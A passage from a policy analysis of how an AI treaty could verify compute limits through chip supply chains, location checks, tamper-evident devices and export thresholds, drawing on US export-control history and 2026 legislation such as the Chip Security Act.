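The memory makers may be the easiest of these suppliers to avoid. AI chips need very fast memory because inference spends much of its time moving data. TurboQuant cuts the memory needed for part of that data by a factor of 4.3. More methods like it could make chips with ordinary memory good enough for some inference, and a monitor at the memory makers would miss those chips.

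China is the main exception to this concentration. Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cite an estimate that new US licences would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, which implies an expected output of fewer than 500,000. Half a million chips is about a fortieth of Epoch AI's worldwide count of leading AI chips, but that many H200s could in theory supply the 280,000 chip-hours of a banned run in about 35 minutes.

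Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing approves some chip imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips. Nvidia's H200 still has better software, faster links between chips and more performance per watt than Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best. Automated research could narrow the software gap fairly quickly. OpenAI took less than two months to get three unfamiliar models running well on Jalapeño with AI writing the code, and Chinese engineers could use the same approach. But better software would not give SMIC the lithography machines it lacks.

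A way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories would weaken the checks far more. Barnett calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, because chip-making is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed.

Automated research could shorten the decades that new processes have taken to mature if much of that time goes into interpreting experiments and choosing the next one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new process needed 20 rounds of trial production and each took six months, as Jalapeño's first samples did. The work would take ten years, but if AI researchers learned enough from each round to need only five rounds, it would take two and a half years. They could also run several trials at once if they had the equipment. However, none of the AI results from 2026 described above involved a new manufacturing process, and engineers would still have to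 build the machines, obtain very pure materials and find out why some chips fail. Barnett's judgement therefore looks sound for the next few years, but it relies on a historical pace set by human researchers.

### Faster design of verification features

Automated design could help the inspectors too. Petrie and Aarne suggested putting an interlock in the network card, which would mean modifying an existing device. Design Conductor 2.0 made a comparable change in about four hours when it added the summing circuits to an existing switch, although Krishna and colleagues had to give it unusually detailed instructions.

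Ansari notes that nobody has published a figure for how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through FlexHEG's guarantee processor. Agents could help by designing and simulating many versions. The interlock would need fast encryption to protect what passes between chips, and this part of the problem already looks manageable. The agent's encryption circuit handles more than 400 gigabits a second in a simulated seven-nanometre process. Jalapeño's links carry 800 gigabytes a second, or 6,400 gigabits, so 16 copies would be enough. They would occupy less than two square millimetres in total, about 0.2% of a chip as large as Jalapeño's main die. The interlock would also have to inspect the traffic and keep its logs, and those tasks may be more demanding.

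Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip checks need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread as buyers replace older chips. If AI halved the development time, the total would fall from 5.5–8 years to 4.75–6 years. Faster design would not speed up the replacement of older chips. Rival governments would also want their own engineers to examine the circuits, and human review is already the bottleneck for Verkor.

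Some features need no new chip hardware. Nvidia has written software that can indicate which country certain chips are operating in, according to Tang and Tran. It appears to work only on the recent Blackwell generation.

### Monitoring design software and foundries

Two of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's study of research restrictions target chip design. They are relevant if a treaty forbids research into better AI chips, but they could also enforce a rule that every new AI chip include verification features.

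The first would have suppliers of design software limit their most advanced tools to approved organisations and look for signs of forbidden work. Foundries would do the same with their process design kits, the files that describe what a particular factory can make. A designer cannot prepare a layout for a factory without its kit.

Commercial AI agents run on the design-software suppliers' own tools, so a supplier could see much of what they do. But Design Conductor laid out its first processor with open-source software, which no company controls. Krishna and colleagues also expect agents to make it easier to switch between suppliers' tools. Restrictions on software would then be easier to avoid, though a designer would still need the foundry's process design kit.

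The second mechanism would monitor fabrication. A foundry receives a chip's complete layout, which inspectors could use to estimate the chip's speed, memory connections and links to other chips. They could also take finished chips apart to confirm that the factory had made the declared design. Inspectors would compare each new chip with earlier ones if the treaty froze chip performance, or check that it had a meter if the treaty required one.

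Companies will not like showing their layouts to inspectors from a rival country, since a layout reveals most of what makes a chip competitive. Software could do the first comparison and report only whether the design complies, but both governments would have to trust that software. Inspectors could avoid the secrecy problem by dismantling chips bought on the open market, but they would need access to the foundry to check chips that a government makes for itself and never sells.

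## Whether the checks can be built and defended in time

Inspectors at a foundry can confirm that a new chip has the agreed features only if engineers have already designed features that work. Ansari adapted a scale that engineers use to judge new technology and rated how close each of twenty hardware mechanisms is to a working design.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working product or prototype exists | Inspecting data centres, metering a building's power, export controls |
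| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks run by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign, chips that refuse fast links outside an approved group |

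The mechanisms a treaty most needs tend to be rated less ready than the others. Most of the ready ones help a government supervise companies or restrict sales. Six of the twenty mechanisms are meant to verify an owner's claims about its chips, and of those six, states could use only physical inspection today. On-chip metering and proof of training, which Ansari considers among the most necessary for a treaty, still need years of work.

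Some of the remaining work is technical. According to Ansari, the H100's secure enclave can attest to a job on a single chip, but a frontier training run uses thousands, and Nvidia has suggested that later chips will remove this limit. Other problems are closer to constitutional ones. For example, if a training run needs signatures from several governments, someone has to decide what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

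Ansari's timetable of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for the new chips to spread, comes from a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School were more hopeful in 2025, judging that states could verify what happens in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two views are largely compatible, because engineers can add cameras, network taps and power meters to an existing data centre, while a meter in the silicon requires a new chip. The most convincing prototypes of 2026 are also add-ons, such as the probes on power cables that detected disguised training in the laboratory. For on-chip mechanisms, Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype.

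### The Chip Security Act as a test case

Location checks are a good test of how fast a check can go from proposal to use, because many existing chips already contain the secret key these checks need. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described a successful demonstration on H100s in 2025, using servers rented from Google. It also cited IAPS estimates that a full rollout might take as little as six months and the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS expected the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

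Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. The first version gave the government 180 days to require exporters to secure their chips. Critics called this unrealistic because a major change to a chip's architecture takes two or three years. James Petrie, one of FlexHEG's designers, replied that the necessary key was already inside Nvidia's processors.

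The deadlines then grew longer. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training and wants a treaty to pause AI, but the comparison quotes the bill directly.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if the Act becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
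| Exported chips need a basic security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Exporters must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Government assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Government requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

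The Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits of the buyer's site as the basic mechanism instead of a location check, but Rehman points out that an owner who knows the audit date can move the chips beforehand. The committee's text also allows but does not require the department to record where every exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record would be a large part of the registry that a treaty needs.

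By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill would also include two related measures, one barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting foreign sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

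If the committee's deadlines become law, the first requirement could take effect as late as two years and seven months after the bill's introduction. IAPS thought engineers could roll out the required check in six months, and politics accounts for most of the difference. The bill also involves only one country regulating its own exporters. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which Chinese negotiators would presumably want to check first.

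#### What the industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups asked Congress to study the technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Another worry was that foreign customers would distrust chips with tracking features and buy from Huawei.

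Nvidia's representatives, however, told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, that "of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster now plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. That would bring American law much closer to the licensing schemes proposed for treaties.

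Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Negotiators would be wise to have their own engineers assess whether a check is feasible, since a manufacturer's public position may depend on what it hopes to sell.

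Fleet Intelligence still falls short of what a treaty check would need. It covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when the new requirement would start or what would happen to a customer that refused. The signed evidence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so most chips already smuggled are probably too old to support it.

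A rival government would also have to trust the results. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Nvidia replied that they contained no "kill switches" or back doors. When Congress moved to add the three measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The same location feature could help verify a treaty, but probably not while an American company runs it for audits by the American government.

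### What tracking can achieve

The most detailed assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method by how accurate and secure it was, and by whether regulators could repeat it and verify the result.

The candidates included inspections in person, by video and by post, inventory software, and several ways of estimating a chip's location remotely. Only in-person inspections and timed replies to trusted servers met all four criteria. Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The researchers still recommend using both, because somebody has to visit the site to confirm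 the suspicion that a reply raises.

CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also says their shortcomings have had too little attention. At best, the checks place a chip to within about 20 miles, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet, and a well-resourced opponent might make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

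A treaty body could copy some of CSET's recommendations. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the servers. It also recommends letting companies choose among acceptable methods during a trial period before the government settles on any of them. Under a treaty, the United States and China would have to agree on the independent organisation.

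Export controls can tolerate more smuggling than a treaty that bans training runs above a fixed threshold. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner), an interview about the report, Feldgoise says that smuggling can't be stopped completely and that the aim is to break up large rings. That aim makes sense if the United States mainly wants to have more chips than China. It works much less well for the treaty, because a training run at the threshold needs so few chips. If smugglers tried to move 225,000 chips a year and location checks stopped 90% of them, the remaining 22,500 could still fill about 1,400 clusters of 16.

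### The chips already sold

The figure of 225,000 a year comes from an estimate, cited by Tavenner, that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer the size of the trade from the part that investigators have found. American indictments and press investigations have revealed just over ten smuggling schemes, and nobody knows whether those represent half of the trade or a tenth.

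Smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Sales records are therefore a poor starting point for a registry. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, or 18%, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Most of the difference was ordinary business, since companies used Singapore to centralise their invoices, but some of the chips ended up in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

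Registries and location checks can sometimes reach chips that are already in use. A meter or a guarantee processor built into the silicon cannot, so its coverage depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. Suppose the world's total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of k each year and nobody retires an old chip. If capacity is 1 when the first chips with the new feature go on sale, it is k^t after t years, of which the old chips still supply 1. The share of capacity that has the feature is therefore:

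1 − 1/k^t

| Yearly growth in capacity (k) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If capacity doubles each year, coverage would reach 94% in the four years that Aarne and colleagues allowed. If governments accepted 75%, it would take two years instead of four. In a programme that began in January 2027, coverage would start to grow between mid-2028 and January 2031 and reach 75% two years later, between mid-2030 and the start of 2033.

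But the percentages make the checks look more effective than they are. If the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count had no built-in check, they would supply only 6% of capacity after four years, but all of them would still exist. Even if inspectors found 99% of them, about 200,000 would be missing. Someone could spread those over 200 sites of 1,000 chips each, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services would notice a data centre of that size.

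Unchecked capacity keeps growing while the checks are being developed. At the same rate of growth, it would be 2.8 times today's after 18 months of development and 16 times after four years. Faster development therefore brings the first checked chips sooner and leaves fewer unchecked ones to find.

Limiting chip production would slow the spread of the new feature, because the rapid turnover in the table depends on factories making a great many new chips. If a treaty held growth to 20% a year, only about half of the capacity would have the feature after four years. States that slowed production would have to modify the old chips, confine them to inspected buildings or destroy them. Petrie and Aarne's idea of putting the interlock in the network card would be especially useful in that case.

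### Who might attack the devices

Even a check on every chip fails if the owner can defeat it. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary: commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. How secure a device must be depends heavily on which of these owns it.

A company risks its reputation, government fines and being reported by its own employees. It might alter a reading if that took only a change of software, but it has reason to avoid anything that an auditor could prove. A smuggling ring cares less about being caught and mainly wants each chip to be cheap to convert, so a defence that adds a week of laboratory work per chip could ruin its business. A state can keep the chips for years, employ its own laboratories and forbid its engineers to talk. It may also have spies at the company that designed the chip.

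Treaty verification has to withstand this last opponent, and commercial security is not designed to do so. Researchers with physical access to machines have already broken the attestation of commercial secure enclaves, and much of what a treaty would require of chips depends on attestation. Ansari also cites the repeated flaws that researchers found in SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, as a reason not to assume that the next design will be secure.

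#### Seals that show when someone has opened them

This is why Ansari prefers tamper-evident devices to tamper-proof ones. Tamper-evident devices only have to make attacks visible to a later inspector, not defeat every one.

Random sampling helps the inspectors. If the owner has tampered with a share p of its chips, and inspectors examine n chips chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is about (1 − p)^n. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared H100s and opens 1,000 of them to alter them, so that p is 1%. Those 1,000 chips could complete a run at the draft treaty's ban threshold in about 12 days. Inspectors who examine 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the examination destroyed the chips, the sample would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices, compared with some $3 billion for all 100,000. If a skilled attacker could hide the traces half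 the time, inspectors would need to examine about 600 chips for the same confidence.

The sample has to be random, and the owner must have no time to swap the altered chips for clean ones, so Rehman's complaint about "periodic" audits applies here as well as to location. The method also requires inspectors to come back and examine the chips. Nobody will do that for a smuggled chip, so against smugglers a device would have to disable itself when opened.

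Sampling does nothing against a flaw that an attacker can exploit through software alone, since the seal stays intact.

#### What engineers can repair after sale

| Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| The agreed threshold is out of date | Send an update, if the device has programmable rules |
| The firmware has a flaw | Send a signed update |
| An attacker has stolen one chip's secret key | Remove that key from the list of trusted chips, once someone notices |
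| An encryption method fixed in the circuits has become unsafe | Replace the hardware |
| The permanent memory contains the wrong verification key | Replace the hardware |
| The enclosure is easier to open than its designers thought | Inspect more often, or replace it |

Storing the key that checks licences in permanent memory stops an owner from substituting a false one. But it also prevents the checking key from being replaced if someone steals the issuer's signing key or the signature method fails.

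Updates also take time to reach every device. The FlexHEG designers gave three months as an example of the interval between updates. At that interval, an owner with 1,000 H100s who learned of a flaw just after one update could wait until the next was due and complete seven runs at the ban's threshold before then. The parties would need a much shorter deadline for serious flaws, but they would then have to accept that a hurried update might introduce mistakes into machines that run a good part of the economy.

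The checks would carry more risk if they could also switch chips off. Ansari thinks that many states would refuse to give one party that power, and that designers have not worked out in detail how several parties could share it. A flaw in an off-switch might also let a criminal or a foreign government disable chips whose owners had followed every rule.

#### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

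AI systems now find security flaws quickly, so a device may receive far more scrutiny in a few days than a specialist team could once have given it in months. This may be the most immediate effect of automated research on a treaty that relies on hardware, because it doesn't require anyone to invent a better way to train AI.

Defenders can use the same tools, and in some respects they are better placed than attackers because they have the complete design and can search it for flaws before manufacturing begins. If the design is open, like that of FlexHEG's guarantee processor, governments that distrust each other can use their own AI systems to check the same circuits. Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in small secure enclaves that people had found only by hand. With such tools, the designers could have corrected those flaws before sale.

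The defenders' advantage is strongest for software, because they can keep finding and fixing flaws for as long as the chip is in use. Flaws in fixed circuits have to be found and fixed before the design goes to the factory. A chip designed in 2027 may still be running in 2032, when an attacker can examine it with AI five years newer than its designers had. That gap matters little if AI improves slowly, but if automated research speeds AI up, attackers will have tools that the designers of every device in the field could not test against.

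This is a reason to keep as little as possible in permanent circuits, and to prefer equipment that technicians can replace without discarding the AI chip. Physical attacks are a partial exception to the whole argument, because although AI can suggest where to look, somebody still has to obtain the chip, open it and work on it, and each step can leave evidence.

### Inspection and switching off

If the devices are late or somebody breaks them, states can fall back on human inspectors. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a data centre continuously. It is also less developed than this rating suggests. A proposal for auditing AI companies, which Ansari cites, sets out four levels of assurance. The highest is meant to detect an owner who is actively deceiving the auditors, and it includes short-notice visits, constant monitoring and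 destructive hardware tests. According to the proposal, this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The simpler fallback, which Barnett described, is for inspectors to confirm that the chips have no power. Better training methods would not weaken this check, because they cannot run on chips that are switched off. Inspectors can use ordinary meters, and infrared images can show from outside whether a large building is still giving off heat.

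States could agree to run only chips with a working check and seal the rest, rather than switch off everything. If capacity doubles each year, the turnover formula implies that sealing the unchecked chips would remove half of the world's AI computing capacity one year after checked chips went on sale, a quarter after two years and about 6% after four. Governments might well accept the loss after four years even if they could not after one.

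Under the same rule, the parties could respond to a newly discovered flaw by shutting down every chip of the affected design until its maker had fixed the flaw. This would be expensive if most of the world used that design. States could reduce the risk by approving several designs, but they would then have more designs to examine. Neither measure would help with smuggled, undeclared chips, which would keep running until somebody found them.

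## Whether rules about chips and factories last longer than rules about models

A verification device can work as intended and still enforce an outdated rule. Defenders of hardware-enabled verification expect rules about chips to go out of date more slowly than rules about models, because chips come from a few factories while training methods change constantly. Past rules allow a partial test of this expectation, since the United States has limited exports of powerful computers for decades, and both it and the European Union chose thresholds for AI training in 2023.

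A rule can limit four different things:

| What the rule limits | Example | What inspectors check | When the rule stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and their machines | Controls on lithography machines | Where the machines are and what they make | Someone makes good AI chips with other equipment |
| The number and place of chips | The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities | Registries, location checks and visits | A dangerous project needs few chips, or a kind nobody registered |
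| The computation in a training run | The draft treaty's ban above 10^24 FLOP | Meters, snapshots and logs | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computation |
| What a finished model can do | A ban on models that can automate AI research | Tests of the model | Testers miss an ability that the model has |

Inspectors check a compute threshold at the chips, but the number itself comes from a belief about models. The treaty's drafters chose 10^24 FLOP because of what models trained at that scale could do with the methods of 2025. A threshold can therefore fail in two unrelated ways. The meter may miss some operations, which engineers can fix by improving it, or the belief may be out of date, which a better meter can't fix.

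The EU's AI Act makes this mixture explicit. Its strictest duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities", and it uses training computation only as evidence of those capabilities, presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Thresholds on training

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. The rules became enforceable in August 2026. If the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, they grew roughly a hundredfold between when the threshold was chosen and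 when it became enforceable.

Anyone updating the threshold first has to decide whether to raise or lower it. Article 51(3) of the Act requires changes when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading models should raise the threshold about fivefold a year, to match the growth of the largest training runs. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a certain ability should lower it by a factor of 3 a year, on a low estimate of algorithmic progress. After three years, the first regulator's threshold would have risen from 10^25 to about 10^27 FLOP, while the second's would have fallen to about 4 × 10^23, more than 3,000 times lower than the first.

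So far, the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

In the United States, the reporting rules for hardware and training lasted equally long because both were in the same executive order. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also set a reporting threshold for clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s, combined with fast network links. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could update its thresholds.

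California used the same number in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law counts later training of the same model as well as the original run, and requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious safety incidents, and large developers must also publish their safety plans.

None of this history shows how well hardware can verify compliance with a compute threshold. As Ansari notes, the EU's rule and the revoked American order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

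In 2024, Hooker doubted the other half, the belief about models, and suggested replacing fixed numbers with a threshold that moves each year with the models developers build. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter, because developers can estimate training computation before training starts and regulators can check it cheaply. Models above the threshold then get a closer look, and other evidence should determine what their developers have to do.

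That is a good defence of the European and Californian rules, because a threshold set too low mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. It is a weaker defence of the draft treaty's ban, which applies without any closer look at the model. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the treaty even if the model is harmless, and inspectors could approve a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP that produces a dangerous one. The draft's middle tier, where developers report their plans and wait for approval, is closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind.

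Later proposals have tried to fix the thresholds. Ansari cites one by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Tang and Tran discuss thresholds for customers who rent chips from cloud companies. If a customer could split a run across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the size of run that regulators wanted to catch. Cloud companies might then have to compare payment details and access times across accounts, including those of legitimate universities and start-ups.

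### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

Rules about hardware can go out of date quickly too. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. The limit was a number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1993 to January 2002, the president changed it seven times and raised it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). (GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.)

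| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

Ordinary processors were improving fast, and buyers could link them into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the export control system for computers ineffective because it controlled single machines. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the limit then in force, from parts that needed no licence. A research centre in India, one of the countries under the stricter limits, had a cluster.

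Officials disagreed about how much this mattered, as people now do about distributed training. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clusters had made effective control impossible. A Defense Department analysis from the previous October had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were harder to operate than to build.

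Technology does not explain every increase in the export threshold, however. *Export Controls*, GAO's 1998 testimony, suggested that China, Russia and India could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. When the White House justified the later increase to 190,000 MTOPS, it used a computer industry prediction that servers of about that power would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the White House had named and found only one making such a server.

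Defense officials told GAO that the market, and the administration's view of what it could control, had determined the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs, so the government had kept its rule enforceable by giving up most of the rule's purpose. A treaty body could make the same choice if it raised a limit whenever small clusters became too hard to find.

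The unit of measurement also went out of date. GAO reported in 2000 that experts considered MTOPS obsolete, but the government did not replace it until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these export controls, explained the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which even cheap processors could by then perform quickly for multimedia, so it overstated some machines' scientific power by up to a factor of two.

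The new measure counted only operations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second. Regulators multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which suited some military calculations, and by 0.3 for other processors. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion. This was sensible for weapons research but a poor guide to AI, because most AI training uses the shorter numbers that regulators had excluded. The United States therefore needed another measure when it began to restrict AI chips.

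The 2006 measure is still in use, but its limit has kept rising. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit in 2011, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) record further increases. By 2022 ordinary business servers were approaching the limit, which was then 29. The Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70, which the participating states expected to be enough for "a few years' growth".

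Those states belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls by consensus. By 2002 the United States had raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the others' agreement, while theirs stayed at 28,000. This gave American exporters an advantage, and State Department officials worried that later agreements would be harder to reach. The parties to an AI treaty could disagree over a threshold in the same way if one of them changed it alone.

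Officials also repeatedly overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS in another part of the regulations when they raised the main limit. The draft treaty's thresholds for training runs and clusters depend on each other, so whenever its technical body changed one, it would have to check the other.

Inspectors also could not always visit the computers after sale. In January 2002, American officials had more than 700 visits outstanding in China because the Chinese government decided when each could take place. A location check could reduce the need for such visits, but inspectors would still depend on the host government to see a chip in person.

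### Three versions of the limits on AI chips

The first American limits on AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for China only if a chip reached two limits, one on how fast it could calculate and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with two new chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could do AI arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced.

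The limit on link speed was based on the assumption that slower connections would make chips much less useful for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the slower connections did not stop a skilled team. A rule about chips can therefore depend on an assumption about models, and this rule lasted only a year.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition about links and kept the original limit on speed, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. It also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's computing power divided by its area. CSET thinks officials wanted to cover weaker data-centre chips, but that lowering the speed limit alone would also have caught gaming chips and old products. The density limit helped them separate modern designs from the rest. Export Compliance Daily reported that the revision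 would cover the A800 and H800.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the revised limits. The next changes had more to do with politics than engineering. The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025, reversed it a few months later, and in December said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200 (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. Chips in the H200's class still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

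Total processing performance is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a four-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a sixteen-bit one. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). The limit in 2022 was 4,800.

Some other conditions are harder to design around. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to American users, so the limit rises as American sales grow. But critics cited by Khawam warned, much as GAO had warned Congress in 2002, that the United States would struggle to find out what happened to the machines once they were in China.

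The administration had changed its mind about the purpose of the export controls, and now hoped that selling chips would keep Chinese developers on American hardware. The H200 had not become less useful, although Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said when announcing the rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology".

Khawam also describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill meant to make the limits harder to evade and harder to change. A House committee passed it in January 2026. The bill would give Congress a chance to block sales to China of existing chips such as the H200. Officials would have to refuse a licence for any chip that reached similar processing performance and first went on sale after 1 January 2026. A company would then gain nothing by designing a chip just under the higher limit for the most advanced chips.

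The bill would also keep its thresholds unchanged for at least 24 months after the president sent Congress a strategy on AI. That might protect them from lobbying, but it would not stop algorithmic progress. If methods improved tenfold a year, a given chip could do a hundred times as much useful training after 24 months.

### Factories and lithography machines

Rules about chipmaking equipment have needed at least as many revisions as rules about chips. The 2022 regulation covered both. In October 2023, on the same day that the government changed the chip limits, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) added more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement to 21 more countries. The government tightened the equipment rules again in December 2024, and the defence bill before Congress in December 2026 would add restrictions on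 foreign sales and servicing.

Unlike the changes to the chip limits, each of these changes made the rule broader. China's SMIC had learned to make advanced chips on older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, so restricting only the newest machines was not enough. The basic idea, that nobody can produce AI chips in large numbers without very specialised equipment, has held up better than any particular list of that equipment.

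Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would fare. They try to keep chipmaking machines out of a country, so they fail if its engineers manage with worse ones. A treaty would let inspectors into factories, and would have to cover every factory able to make AI chips. As engineers got more out of older machines, inspectors would have more factories to watch, but they wouldn't have to predict which machine mattered most. Inspectors would still miss a factory that a state built in secret.

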